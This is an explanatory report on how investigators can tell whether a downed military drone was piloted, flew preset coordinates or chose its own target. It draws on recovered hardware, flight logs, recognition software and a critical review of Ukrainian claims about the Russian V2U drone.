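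Many letters go unanswered. In the period covered by its 2019 report, the panel sent 417 letters to states, companies and other bodies and received 213 replies. Under its next mandate, from February 2020, it wrote to states 205 times and received 116 replies. The panel most needed help from Turkey and the UAE, the main foreign suppliers of the two sides, but its records show that Turkey answered three of eleven letters and the UAE nine of eighteen. The panel can reach a finding without a reply, as the Blue Arrow case shows, but its experts then have to infer what they could have read in a sales record. Some parties that don't reply at first respond later. Haftar's forces gave no formal answer to twelve letters in the 2019 reporting period, but in February 2024 they sent the panel a 556-page response to its previous report.

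A veto can end a panel. On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the annual renewal of the 15-year-old panel on North Korea. The panel's experts then went to Ukraine and signed their report on the Kharkiv debris five days before their mandate expired on 30 April. The United States and its allies accused Russia of trying to escape scrutiny of its own arms purchases, according to ABC News' *Research expert tells UN it has 'irrefutably' established missile debris in Ukraine*. When the Council discussed the missiles that June, the head of Conflict Armament Research presented the evidence on the debris.

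The United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other countries then set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) to do similar work outside the UN. Its first report covers January 2024 to April 2025 and relies mainly on information from the participating states, international organisations and civil society. Russia cannot veto the team, but it can dismiss the findings as partisan more easily than those of a panel that the whole Council appointed, because the governments that run the team oppose North Korea and support Ukraine. The Libya panel was still reporting in May 2026, though any of the Council's five permanent members could end it by vetoing its renewal.

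## What can the hardware of a downed drone show about who controlled it?

The UN panels examined bolts and serial numbers to find out who had supplied a missile. To find out how a drone was controlled, investigators search the same kind of wreckage for equipment that would have linked the drone to a pilot, or for a sensor and processor that would have let software find a target. A part may be present without having been used, so hardware mainly helps rule out modes of control. It identifies the mode used only if it rules out all the others.

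### Links to a pilot

Most pilots steer small drones by radio, which requires a command receiver and an antenna on the drone. A satellite navigation antenna cannot receive commands because it picks up only positioning signals. A video transmitter alone would let somebody watch the attack but not change it.

An examiner who tests a downed drone's radio only on the usual frequencies might wrongly conclude that the drone could not receive commands. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Military Analyze Russian Drone Equipped with MV Tech* describes a captured Russian first-person-view (FPV) drone, a type that a pilot flies by watching video from its camera. Its custom antenna worked on a non-standard frequency to avoid the jammers common on the front line.

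A mobile modem connects a drone to the phone network, so its pilot can be far away. Ukrainian investigators found a modem-router with a SIM card from a Ukrainian phone company in a V2U, a Russian attack drone, according to Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone*. The card may lead investigators to the company's records of when and where the modem connected. The modem shows only that somebody could have piloted the drone, because drones also use modems to send pictures home or communicate with each other. In the Geran-3, a Russian jet-powered attack drone, Ukrainian military intelligence found a camera and a video modem with an advertised range of up to 300 kilometres. According to heise online's *Russian jet kamikaze drone with Raspberry Pi 4*, these drones are assumed to use such modems to communicate within a swarm.

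A satellite terminal, like a modem, can carry all the signals a distant pilot needs. The Starlink terminal on the Molniya-2R, a Russian reconnaissance drone, carries video, telemetry and control commands, according to RBC-Ukraine.

Some pilots steer through a fibre-optic cable that unwinds from a spool as the drone flies. Kateryna Bondar's 2026 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, notes that long cables add weight, reduce the payload and limit endurance. A crew would be unlikely to accept these drawbacks for a drone that needed no pilot, so a spool is better evidence of a pilot than a radio is, although the cable may have snapped before the final dive. A drone with a cable also needs no command radio, so a missing receiver is weak evidence that the drone had no pilot until investigators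 have looked for a spool.

If investigators can exclude every kind of communication link, probably nobody steered the drone in flight. But it may have been following preset coordinates rather than selecting a target itself, or a person may have given it a picture of the target before take-off. CSIS describes a Russian procedure in which a ground station selects a target found by a reconnaissance drone, then sends the target's coordinates and selected images to an attack drone before launch or before the final approach. A drone that received its picture on the ground would need no receiver in flight, even though a person had chosen the specific target.

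Investigators need to exclude any means of receiving commands at the distance where the drone attacked, so the range of its communications hardware matters too. The V2U's parts list includes an Intel adapter for Wi-Fi and Bluetooth, according to SMG Conferences. A crew could use such an adapter to load a mission on the ground, but could hardly steer a drone with it from tens of kilometres away.

### Navigation, cameras and rangefinders

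A drone can use satellite navigation whether a pilot steers it, it follows a preset route or its software searches for targets, so finding a receiver does not show which of these controlled it. The lack of a receiver does not rule out preset coordinates either, because some drones navigate by the terrain below them.

Reports on recovered parts often call this kind of navigation "autonomous". Katola (2026), in *Ukraine finds US-made navigation sensor inside Russia's new jet-powered drone*, describes a sensor from the Geran-4 that reduces gyroscope drift and so improves the accuracy of the drone's "autonomous navigation". The sensor helps the drone keep to its course, but finding it does not show who or what chose the target.

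A camera also doesn't show by itself whether a person or software chose the target. It can send images to a pilot, a tracker that follows a marked object, a program that recognises trucks, or one that compares the ground with a map. A drone without any imaging sensor is easier to interpret, because neither a pilot nor software could have used images from it to pick a target.

A drone without a camera or an AI chip could still have selected its target. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *Nvidia Jetson microcomputer found in russia's new Monochrome missile* (August 2026) listed parts of a passive radar seeker that Russia had begun to install on the Geran-2, its version of the Iranian Shahed-136 attack drone. The seeker detects the emissions of air-defence radars so that the drone can attack them, much as the Harpy does. An examiner who looked only for a camera and an AI chip would miss the seeker.

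Rangefinders are of limited use in determining whether a human selected the target. On the Lancet, a Russian loitering munition, the rangefinder sets off the warhead at a chosen distance from the target, to defeat the protective cages that crews put around their vehicles. Faragasso's *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts* says this happens after the drone has locked on. Other drones carry a laser altimeter, which measures their height above the ground. Neither instrument selects the target, and a drone without either could still select one from camera images.

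### The onboard computer

Jamming makes it impractical for a drone to send images to a distant server and wait for an answer, so software that selects targets by sight has to run on board. A missing AI chip is therefore evidence against this kind of autonomy, as Kallenborn argues, but investigators should ask how much computing power the drone had, whatever its maker called the chip. CSIS points out that advanced algorithms can also run on processors without a graphics unit, though usually more slowly or less well. The captured FPV drone processed its camera images on an Orange Pi 5, a miniature computer that costs $120 to $150.

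A powerful processor can have many uses besides selecting targets. The Molniya-2R, a reconnaissance drone, carries a Raspberry Pi 5 and a small Windows computer. ZALA Aero, which makes the Lancet, also sells civilian drones with onboard software that recognises fires, floods and faults in energy installations and marks them for the people watching. Anyone who found such a computer in a wreck without knowing the drone's purpose could easily mistake it for part of an autonomous weapon.

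Ukrainian military intelligence found an Nvidia Jetson Orin in a Russian cruise missile, the S-71 Monochrome, and wrote only that the module "may indicate" the use of AI. Even if the missile did use AI, the software might have helped it to navigate or to home in on a target that a person had already chosen.

### The Orion, the Molniya and the Lancet

The Orion is a large Russian reconnaissance and strike drone, and its manufacturer, Kronshtadt, has advertised its AI since before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Ukrainian specialists examined recovered Orions and found many ordinary American commercial components, but not the advanced onboard computing that AI usually requires. The internal parts varied from one drone to another, but their technical level was much the same. CSIS concludes that the Orion is a conventionally piloted aircraft with some automated assistance.

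This argument from absence is convincing for the aircraft itself, but much of the AI that Kronshtadt advertised was in the operator's workstation on the ground. The company said in 2021 that the workstation combined data from several sensors into a three-dimensional picture, including objects that were hard to see in the raw video. Examining a crashed Orion can show that the aircraft was poorly equipped to pick a target by itself, but not whether software on the ground had drawn the operator's attention to one.

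The ordinary Molniya is a much cheaper drone, made of foam and plywood, that flies into its target. An operator guides it there, according to *Enemy adapted the "Molniya" drone for Aerial Reconnaissance* (2025), a report by ArmyInform, the Ukrainian military's news agency. CSIS reports that the operator locks onto a target at the end of the flight. The onboard computer then follows a moving object that stands out from its background and corrects the drone's course, so the attack continues even if the link fails. The software does not classify the object it is following as, for example, a tank or a tractor.

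By the definitions in this field, that is terminal guidance, and a human selected the target. A weak processor in the wreck would be evidence against object recognition, but a stronger one would not show whether a human selected the target, because a drone that finds its own targets can carry the same camera, processor and receiver as one with terminal guidance.

Sources disagree about what the parts in a Lancet drone allow it to do. A crew of two launches the Lancet from a catapult and controls it from the ground. It contains a camera, a satellite navigation module and an Nvidia Jetson TX2, which Faragasso says enables the drone to seek and track objects autonomously, alone or in groups. Ukrainians displayed a Lancet with this Jetson in March 2023, but ArmyInform's *Ukraine's Military Intelligence Releases Detailed Information on Russian Loitering Munitions* (2026) still says that an operator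 guides the Lancet in real time and that Russia was trying to add autonomous targeting.

A Lancet operator told an interviewer that an auxiliary AI feature called "Ira" can take over in the final approach and refine the drone's aim, even against fast-moving armour. Such a computer may be running this feature. If crews normally use it this way, a person picks the target and the software helps the drone hit it. The Jetson is consistent with both this account and Faragasso's more ambitious one, so its presence doesn't show which is right. The operator's testimony and the Ukrainian description make human selection the better assumption for an ordinary Lancet strike, but this evidence doesn't come from the hardware.

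### Tracing the components

Most published work on drone parts is about where the parts came from. Conflict Armament Research, which helped to identify the North Korean missile in Kharkiv, sends its own investigators to examine recovered weapons. They photograph every item, record the date and place, and interview the forces that hold it, according to its *Component commonalities in advanced Russian weapon systems* (2022). They do not base their findings on social media pictures, because the origin of such pictures is hard to verify and the markings are often not visible. The model and batch numbers on the transistors in Geran drones can be read only under a microscope, according to DW.

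The investigators then ask the manufacturer who bought the part, and trace it from buyer to buyer. They issued more than 1,500 such requests about missiles and drones in Ukraine between February 2022 and April 2025, according to *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (Hayes, 2025), which the organisation co-wrote. One request concerned a Japanese component from a Shahed-136. UN experts had seen the same model in drones that attacked Saudi Arabia in 2019. With the manufacturer's help, the investigators established that the parts came from a single production batch, which had gone to a Hong Kong company in 2017.

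Investigators cannot trace every part that far. Manufacturers mass-produce many parts without serial numbers and lose track of them once distributors resell them. Some parts are counterfeits that carry a well-known company's mark.

Even a perfect trace would lead only to whoever bought the part or built the drone. A Jetson's purchase history is the same whether the drone uses it to choose a truck or to follow one that a pilot has marked. Tracing can still help in two ways to show how a drone was controlled. Identifying the exact modem or processor lets an engineer look up what it can do, and production dates can help to place the drone in a sequence of versions. For example, a voltage converter in a Shahed-136 that fell in Ukraine on 22 April 2023 had left its factory between 9 and 15 January, so the drone's builders must have installed it within about three months.

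The same distinction applies to the largest published count of AI-related drone parts. CSIS started from a Ukrainian military intelligence database, which in January 2026 held more than 5,350 components from Russian weapons. (By early August it held 5,816 from 202 weapons, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine claims it found over 5,000 foreign-made components* (2026).) CSIS picked out the drone components that could contribute to onboard AI and arrived at 705:

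| Type of component | Number | Share from US-headquartered companies |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 465 | about 57% |
| Memory units | 122 | about 69% |
| Sensors | 118 | about 38% |

Chinese companies accounted for less than 9% of the total. A representative of Ukrainian military intelligence told DW that up to 60% of the components in some types of Shahed-136 now come from China, but that figure measures something different, since it covers components in general and only certain types of one drone.

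The count can help officials decide which exports to restrict, but it does not show how many Russian drones select their own targets. CSIS included every processor that could theoretically support AI, and the sensors it counted include accelerometers and gyroscopes, which help a drone fly steadily whether a person or software is controlling it. CSIS acknowledges in the report that finding these components in a drone does not confirm that it operated autonomously.

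### Damage, mixed debris and variants

All these inferences depend on knowing what was in the drone before it crashed. A warhead that works destroys much of the evidence, so the best specimens tend to be drones that failed. The FPV drone with the Orange Pi survived because jamming brought it down before it had locked onto a target, and because its operator had forgotten to arm the charge meant to destroy it when it fell. Investigators of a successful strike may have to rely on an intact drone of the same type. It can show them what the type can do, but not with certainty what the destroyed drone carried.

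Damage causes the most trouble when examiners want to show that a drone lacked a part. If they can't find a receiver, the drone may never have had one, or the receiver may have burnt or landed away from the wreckage. To show that the drone never had one, they need further evidence, such as a circuit board with no place for a receiver or several intact drones of the same version that all lack one. Even simpler questions can remain open after examining the remains of much larger weapons. Hayes reports that Conflict Armament Research documented two missiles with airframes based on the Russian Kh-55 and could not tell from the remnants whether they were decoys or had carried full warheads.

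Debris from several drones can also get mixed up, particularly if the drones hit the same place or soldiers have swept the fragments into a heap. An examiner may then wrongly conclude that one drone carried both a modem and a Jetson that came from different drones. The best protection against this is to photograph each fragment where it lies before anyone moves it.

Finally, a model name may cover several different weapons. Ukrainian specialists have found a camera and a video modem in one type of Geran-2, and Russia has fitted others with the radar seeker to hunt air defences. CSIS lists a Jetson Orin from a Shahed-136, the design on which the Geran-2 is based. Designs also change within months. V2Us that Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 had mobile modems, but those recovered in October and November had none. Someone investigating a V2U strike that November could have relied on an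 accurate report from the summer and wrongly concluded that a pilot might have been flying the drone.

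## What can the data and software recovered from a drone show?

A Jetson computer in the wreckage shows that a drone could have run recognition software. The files stored on it can show which software the drone carried, and sometimes what it did in the last seconds of the flight. But files are easier to destroy than circuit boards, and an examiner can lose some of them just by switching the drone on.

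### Making the drone safe and copying its storage

Most published guidance on examining drones is written for police and covers commercial models, not weapons. The early steps for an armed drone are much the same, except that bomb disposal specialists must deal with the warhead first. *Best Practices for Drone Forensics*, by SWGDE, a US group of digital evidence specialists, recommends turning the drone upside down so that the rotors can't start, and removing the battery if it is undamaged. Whoever collects the drone should photograph it and note whether it was on, how it was damaged, and which phones or controllers were nearby. If defenders used a jammer, they should record when they switched it on and off, because jamming can make a drone fly erratically and investigators may later misread the cause from the data.

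Investigators then put the drone in a Faraday container, which blocks radio signals, so that nobody can wipe its memory remotely. It should stay off for as long as possible. SWGDE warns that some popular models start a new flight log whenever they are switched on, and delete the oldest logs if the storage is full. Examiners therefore remove any memory cards first and copy them through a write blocker, a device that lets a computer read a card but not change it. *Forensic Analysis of the HackRF One with PortaPack Mayhem Firmware* (2026), a study of a small radio transmitter, advises copying the whole card, because deleted recordings may survive in the unused space.

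Internal memory is harder to copy. INTERPOL's *Framework for Responding to a Drone Incident* (2020) recommends starting with the least destructive method that yields the most data, such as connecting a cable. Unsoldering the memory chip is the last resort, because it can ruin the device and the data on recent chips is often encrypted.

Next, the examiner verifies the copy with a hash. An algorithm such as SHA-256 calculates a string of 64 characters from all the data on the original, and another from the copy. If the strings match, the copy is exact. Changing even one bit would produce a different string, so anyone can repeat the calculation years later to check that nobody has altered the copy. A hash can't reveal changes made before it was first calculated. If soldiers kept a drone for a month and edited a file before then, the hash will match the edited file.

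From then on, the examiner works only on the copy. INTERPOL recommends reading it with two different programs, because software sometimes converts times or coordinates wrongly. Examiners can test their programs on NIST's *Drone Images*, a US government collection of data from known drones that includes a hash for every file.

There seems to be no published forensic study of the Jetson, but other users' descriptions show that it is essentially a small Linux computer. *In-situ monitoring additive manufacturing process with AI edge computing* (2023) describes a Jetson Xavier NX that monitored a 3D printer, ran a system based on Ubuntu and had a 128-gigabyte solid-state disk for its AI models. Ordinary forensic tools should be able to read such a disk if it is not encrypted.

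EPFL's *Manual Setup*, a Swiss university's instructions for its own research drones, explains how to copy the disk of a newer Jetson Orin NX by starting it in recovery mode and running a backup script. The procedure is meant for maintenance and includes deleting the log files to save space, which an examiner must not do. If the disk is a separate part, it would be safer to remove it and copy it through a write blocker. Workshops also use such backups to set up several drones from one master disk, so some files on a captured drone may come from the machine used to make the master.

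### Flight logs, settings and images

A flight log is usually the best evidence of how a drone was controlled, because it records what the drone did. Kumar and Kothari (2023), in *Insights to the Forensic Investigation of a Custom Built UAV*, staged the capture of a home-built spy drone and examined it. The autopilot's internal memory held the settings and a planned route, which ended with a return to the launch point. The log, stored on a memory card, showed that the drone flew for 2 minutes and 26 seconds and never returned, because the captors had intercepted it. An examiner with only the planned route would not have known where the drone actually went.

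The log also recorded the pilot's radio inputs. The drone had three flight modes. A pilot steers in two of them, and in the third the drone follows its stored route. If a drone like this was in a piloted mode until impact, and the stick movements followed a moving truck, a person was steering it at the truck. If it was in route mode and received no radio inputs, it was flying to preset coordinates. Many autopilots have another mode in which they take steering commands from a separate computer. A log entry for that mode would show that software steered the dive, but the software may have been following a truck that a pilot had marked.

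A drone's settings can help too. Kumar and Kothari's drone was set to return home if it lost radio contact for more than two seconds. A drone with that setting is unlikely to have dived on a truck several minutes after a jammer cut its link.

Engineers usually write logs to find faults in their own product, so their labels may be ambiguous. "Lock" could mean that a pilot marked a target or that the tracker had found something to follow. The best way to find out what a label means is to perform a known action on an identical drone and compare its memory before and after. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026) used this kind of comparison to identify the files that AI programs leave on ordinary computers.

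Terrain images stored for navigation show which area somebody prepared the drone to fly over, but they are weak evidence about the target. If the drone hit a truck, a stored picture of that same truck would be much stronger evidence, because it suggests that somebody had picked the truck before the dive. Russian ground stations send pictures of this kind to attack drones.

A saved camera frame shows what was in view. If it includes a labelled box that the software drew around a truck, recognition was running, though perhaps only to help a pilot. Equipment on the ground may hold better evidence of what the pilot saw. In *Beware of the Rabbit Hole*, Klier and Baier (2024) built and examined a small drone whose pilot wore video goggles. The goggles saved the video along with the signal strength, the distance to the drone and the figures on the display, so an examiner could recreate the pilot's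 view. Such a recording would show that the video link was live during the approach.

### The recognition model and the attack code

A recognition model consists mostly of weights, millions of numbers that the software combines with the pixels of an image to calculate whether the image contains, say, a truck. Training adjusts the weights until the model's answers are mostly right. No single weight stands for "truck" or "attack". Software could use the same weights to guide a weapon or to count trucks at a border crossing.

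*FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the traces that AI systems leave, concludes that established techniques are good enough to reconstruct what an AI system did from its logs and other records, but that working out a model's intended purpose from its files requires new ones. It adds that investigators can rarely tell from a model's behaviour alone whether its developers intended a particular property. If a model mistakes ambulances for military trucks, for example, the developers may have wanted this or may have had too few pictures of ambulances.

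Developers often store a list of target classes with the model's weights. The list shows what they called the objects they trained the model to find. If it is missing or contains only numbers, examiners can run the model on aerial pictures of military trucks, buses, ambulances, tractors and empty roads, and count how often it reports each class. They need to prepare the images as the drone's software did and use the same confidence threshold. If the drone ignored detections below 60% confidence and the examiners count everything above 30%, they may include many detections that the drone would have ignored. The test covers only the kinds of objects the examiners thought to include.

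In *Achieving Zen*, Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues (2026) recovered a drone's model from a copy of its computer's working memory, taken while the computer was running. The copy contained 9.3 million weights and the code that used them. By comparing both with a library of known models, they identified the base as YOLOv5, a public object detector, and found the parts that the drone's developers had added. They then rebuilt the model and tested it on images, where it scored 0.413 on a standard scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed objects and false detections.

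The method assumes that the software is written in Python and uses common AI frameworks, which may not be true of a weapon. Investigators may still be able to analyze compiled software, because Wu, Zou and colleagues, in *NeuroScope*, reverse-engineered models that a closed-source compiler had turned into machine code for small devices.

The model only detects what is in the picture. The examiner also needs to find the code that can turn a detection into an attack. Oygenblik and colleagues recovered 59,054 functions from the drone's memory, of which only 342 belonged to the model, so the search may be long. The code may only draw a box around a detection on the pilot's screen, it may wait for an operator to confirm the target, or it may send the drone into a dive by itself. In the last case the software could select targets, but the examiner still has to check whether a setting can turn this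 function off and whether it was on during this flight.

### An invented log

The following invented log is for a drone that dived on a truck but failed to explode. It has two versions, which differ in one entry.

| Seconds after take-off | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| 95.0 | Steering command received | Steering command received |
| 611.2 | Truck detected: object 7 | Truck detected: object 7 |
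| 611.9 | Truck detected: object 8 | Truck detected: object 8 |
| 614.6 | Lock command received: object 7 | Object 7 passes attack threshold |
| 614.7 | Attack mode on: object 7 | Attack mode on: object 7 |
| 618.9 | Last entry | Last entry |

In version A, the software detected two trucks, and the drone attacked one of them right after receiving a command to lock onto it. This is good evidence that a person selected the truck, even though the software had detected it first. The examiner would still want to see the ground station, because a program there could have sent the command, and the drone's log would look the same.

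In version B the dive followed the software's own detection. If the code confirms that passing the threshold starts an attack, the software almost certainly chose the truck. The steering command at 95 seconds shows that the log records commands from the ground, so the lack of a lock command is some evidence that nobody sent one. But the log does not show whether the radio link was working at the end, so somebody may still have been able to stop the attack.

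If the log is lost, the examiner still has the model, the attack code, the settings and a saved frame with boxes around both trucks. Together they show that the drone could recognise trucks and that recognition was running when it saved the frame. Either version of the flight could have left these files.

The code might still rule out version B if it never starts an attack without a lock command. If the settings allow attacks without one, both versions remain possible, because an operator can still lock onto a target by hand. The examiner can also run the model on saved frames from the approach. If the model doesn't find the truck in any of them, the software probably didn't choose it. Finding the truck would show only that the software could have chosen it. To learn more, the examiner would need the ground station, which holds most of the flight data, according to *Who Watches the New Watchmen?*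 (Mantas and Patsakis, 2021). After a military strike, the army that launched the drone usually still has the station.

### How the data gets lost

The important events in the invented log all happen in its last eight seconds, which are the easiest to lose. Klier and Baier cut the power to their drone while it was recording, to simulate a crash or an attack. This damaged the video files on board, and even after repair they were up to about ten seconds shorter than the copies in the goggles. If a drone writes its log to disk with a similar delay, the whole attack could be missing from the log.

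Some drones store almost no data. The one Klier and Baier examined had eight USB connections among its parts, but if the pilot had not recorded video, the drone itself would have held no data about its flights. An empty memory is therefore not a sign that somebody erased it.

Encryption can make a perfect copy useless. *An integrated decision-tree framework for UAV forensic data recovery* (Baibussinov, Abitova and Yesbergenov) calls manufacturers' own encryption an insurmountable barrier. Not every manufacturer uses it, and the module at issue in the Zaporizhzhia strike of July 2026 was unencrypted. When the model is encrypted, the computer has to decrypt it to run it, so Oygenblik and colleagues worked from the memory of a running system.

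Working memory loses its contents without power, so the safety advice to remove the battery conflicts with the need to preserve those contents. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, recommend collecting the most short-lived evidence first. For AI systems this is the graphics processor's memory, which later calculations may overwrite almost immediately. They consider recovering this memory largely aspirational unless somebody had set up the system to record it before the incident. Few examiners would attempt the recovery on a drone with an unexploded warhead attached.

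An examiner can copy the drone's storage and then start its computer from a duplicate. This may load the decrypted model and code back into memory, but it won't recreate the detections from the flight, which are lost unless the drone saved them to its disk. Unless the drone carries a recorder built to document its attacks, whether it saved them depends on what its engineers found useful to log.

Fire destroys the storage chips. Baibussinov and colleagues tested 43 storage devices from drones and recovered data from about 90% of those that had stayed below 130°C, but from fewer than 5% of those that had gone above 142°C. The exact threshold is hard to reconcile with their heating equipment, which they had calibrated for 200 to 480°C, but burning fuel or batteries get much hotter than 142°C anyway. They did not test the storage formats of military autopilots.

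Some makers fit drones with an explosive charge next to the electronics, or with software that erases the memory, to destroy the evidence. *Addressing Inadequate Forensic Training and Resources for Law Enforcement* (Jamil, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) lists such countermeasures among the main unsolved problems of drone forensics. These countermeasures don't always work. For example, the operator of one Russian FPV drone forgot to arm the charge.

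### Which drones reach the laboratory

Explosions destroy so much of a drone that examiners mostly see those that failed or that defenders brought down. CSIS, for example, bases its technical conclusions about the V2U on intercepted drones. These can show what the V2U carried, but they may misrepresent how often drones select their own targets, because the mode of control affects which drones survive.

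Suppose an army launches 100 piloted drones and 100 that find their own targets. Jamming brings down 30 of the piloted ones but only 5 of the others, which don't need a radio link. If these are the only drones that reach the laboratory, 86% of the drones examined there will be piloted, although only half of those launched were. Drones that find their own targets can also be overrepresented. One that searches for trucks and finds none may land in a field with an empty battery, whereas a pilot would have picked something else to hit. Examiners should therefore record how each drone came down before they draw conclusions about the drones that weren't recovered.

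Another drawback of jammed drones is that many came down before anyone or anything had selected a target, so even a complete log cannot show how they would have attacked. Duds are more useful because they finished their dives. Warheads also probably fail about as often in piloted drones as in self-targeting ones of the same model, so duds should give a fairer picture of how targets were chosen for the drones that exploded.

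## How far can a warring state's analysis of its enemy's drones be trusted?

When a Russian or Ukrainian drone comes down on land held by the other side, that side's examiners usually get it. Much of what outsiders know about a drone's controls therefore comes from the enemy of the army that launched it. The V2U, a small Russian attack drone, is a good case for testing such reports because Ukraine made a strong claim about it in June 2025, and others have since published enough to check parts of that claim.

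The V2U has a wingspan of 1.2 metres, takes off from a catapult and carries a warhead of about three kilograms. Its first known combat use was in Ukraine's Sumy region in February 2025, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition*.

### What Ukraine published about the V2U

On 9 June 2025 HUR, Ukraine's military intelligence agency, listed the drone's parts on War & Sanctions, a Ukrainian government website about Russian weapons and their suppliers. HUR said the drone's distinctive feature was that it could search for and select targets by itself using AI, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Defense intelligence publishes data on new Russian strike UAV with AI* (2025). HUR's examiners had found an Nvidia Jetson Orin on a Chinese circuit board, a Sony camera sensor, a solid-state drive, a rangefinder and only one satellite-navigation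 module. HUR reasoned that Russia had probably stopped relying on satellite navigation because of Ukrainian jamming, and that the drone presumably navigated by comparing the camera picture with stored photographs of the terrain.

HUR could point to parts that supported its inferences about navigation, yet it hedged those inferences and did not hedge its much bolder claim about targets. The specification on the website was more careful. Sam Vincent's *AI-enabled Russian loitering munition built on NVIDIA, Sony & Intel components* (2025) quotes it as listing object recognition, with "automatic targeting possible". Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* reports from the same analysis that the AI recognises objects and can guide the munition to the target automatically. A drone that does both may still need a person to choose the target.

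The examiners also found a modem with a SIM card from a Ukrainian phone company, and HUR reported that an operator could use this link to fly the drone by video. Kohanets, in *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia’s AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone*, and Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* both describe this manual mode. Both took the detail from HUR, which deserves some credit for publishing it, since it weakens HUR's own headline. But HUR did not report how often crews used each mode, and the parts alone could not show whether a pilot or the software had picked the target of any particular V2U strike that summer.

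### Parts, software and behaviour

CSIS went further in its 2026 report. It concluded in the summary that Russia had "likely" fielded a fully autonomous drone, but left out "likely" in the chapter on the V2U.

Ukraine's best evidence that the V2U attacks autonomously is that some recovered drones had no modem. Those recovered in June and July 2025 had modems, but those recovered in October and November had none (see the section on hardware). Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist who has inspected recovered V2Us, also reported at least three without a modem and concluded that the drone now attacked autonomously, according to Mezha's *Enemy AI drone V2U now able to operate completely without communication*. But the examiners may have overlooked another radio, and even drones without one could have been flying to preset coordinates.

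Modems later returned to the V2U. Militarnyi's *Russian V2U Drone Equipped with Chinese Mesh Modem to Increase Efficiency* shows a mesh modem that Beskrestnov photographed in February 2026. Mesh modems relay signals from drone to drone, which can let an operator control them in real time. The "clear transition" to full autonomy that CSIS described may have been limited to a single batch or variant.

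The evidence from software is harder to assess. CSIS writes that the V2U "reportedly" runs a trained YOLOv5, the public object detector that researchers recovered from another drone's memory, as described in the previous section. It does not explain who found the network in the V2U or how. It adds that the drone recognises vehicles, infrastructure and people by contrast, shape and motion "rather than semantic classification". This is an odd description of YOLOv5, which in its standard form assigns every object it detects to a class, such as "truck", and examines one frame at a time, so it does not use motion. The description better fits the simple tracker in the Molniya, which only follows what a pilot has marked. Somebody seems to have read the V2U's files, because CSIS mentions that recovered software pointed to a planned courier version. CSIS does not list the target classes, which would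 be more useful to an investigator.

CSIS's weakest argument is the one based on the drones' behaviour. It reports that in May 2025 seven V2Us left their planned mission after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled and then attacked. CSIS concludes that the drones selected targets themselves and even made decisions as a group. The incident matches one that Beskrestnov described in Velykyi Burluk, a village in the Kharkiv region. He said that the drones had apparently noticed vehicles near a parcel depot and people at a market. Neither Long War Journal nor Calibre Defence mentions a planned mission when relaying his account. An observer on the ground could hardly have known about a planned mission without files from a drone or information from the Russian crew.

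The timing is a bigger problem, because V2Us recovered in the following two months still had modems. Pilots could therefore have seen the market on their screens and turned the drones towards it. People in the village would have seen the same circling and dives whether or not pilots were steering.

Beskrestnov said the drones' wings were painted different colours so that the drones could recognise one another. CSIS repeats this theory but acknowledges that it is an inference. HUR did not address whether the drones worked as a swarm.

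A later remark by Beskrestnov makes the 2025 claims more doubtful. Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (September 2026) reports him saying that Russia started to enable AI control in the V2U "this year". He may have meant regular use after a year of trials, or the paraphrase may be loose. If he meant it literally, software did not choose the targets in Velykyi Burluk.

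### Many reports, few examinations

Sources disagree about which circuit board holds the V2U's Jetson. Interfax-Ukraine and Hubina (2025), in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*, identify it as the Leetop A203, while CSIS and Long War Journal identify it as the A603. Sales catalogues make the A603 more likely. Mouser's *A603 Carrier Board for Jetson Orin NX/Nano* lists that board for Orin modules, whereas Mouser's *Seeed Studio A203 2 Version Carrier Board* lists the second version of the A203 for older Jetsons. Both boards measure 87 by 52 millimetres, as MyBotShop's *Carrier Board A603* confirms for the A603, so an examiner could easily confuse them.

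The mistake, if it is one, doesn't affect the question of who chose the targets, because either board only connects the Jetson to the camera and other parts. But it shows that HUR's published details can be wrong, and that outsiders can catch an error when HUR names an exact part. It also helps reveal copying, since outlets that repeat "A203" probably took it from HUR without checking. Even the Russian site www1.ru took its account of a Russian drone, *With NVIDIA graphics card and Intel processor* (2025), from a foreign site, The Defense Post. The same parts list in Ukrainian, American and Russian media may therefore come from a single examination.

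Much of the rest comes from Beskrestnov, including the account of the incident in Velykyi Burluk and an estimate that Russia was launching 30 to 50 V2Us a day. He already worked closely with the military in 2025, and by September 2026 he had advised first the defence minister and then the president. His later statements are therefore closer to official statements than to an outside expert's.

Even sceptics relied on such reports. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, published *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) a week before HUR's release. The paper concluded that neither side was using AI drones at scale. It cited footage of a Lancet that locked onto an armoured vehicle and then swerved into a pile of debris. But it also described a Russian drone with coloured wings and a Jetson computer, evidently the V2U, which reportedly selected its own targets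 and needed no operator to authorise the strike. The paper's doubts were about the number and maturity of AI drones, so it neither contradicts nor confirms HUR's claim about this one.

The institute repeated the figure of 30 to 50 launches a day, which does not fit well with its conclusion. That would be 900 to 1,500 launches a month, while CSIS reports roughly 400 Lancet launches in September 2025. Either the V2U was already in wide use that May or the estimate was too high.

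### The MS-series Shahed

HUR worded its next claim of this kind more carefully, describing what the drone could do. In June 2025 Ukrainian forces shot down a Shahed-136 of a new series, marked MS, over the Sumy region. *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI* (Khrystoforov, 2025) reports that it contained a Jetson Orin, an infrared camera and an Iranian-made, jam-resistant satellite-navigation system. HUR said the Jetson let the drone compare camera images with stored models to aim at targets or select them automatically. The examiners also found a radio modem and equipment for transmitting video, telemetry or group commands, so an operator may have been able to take part.

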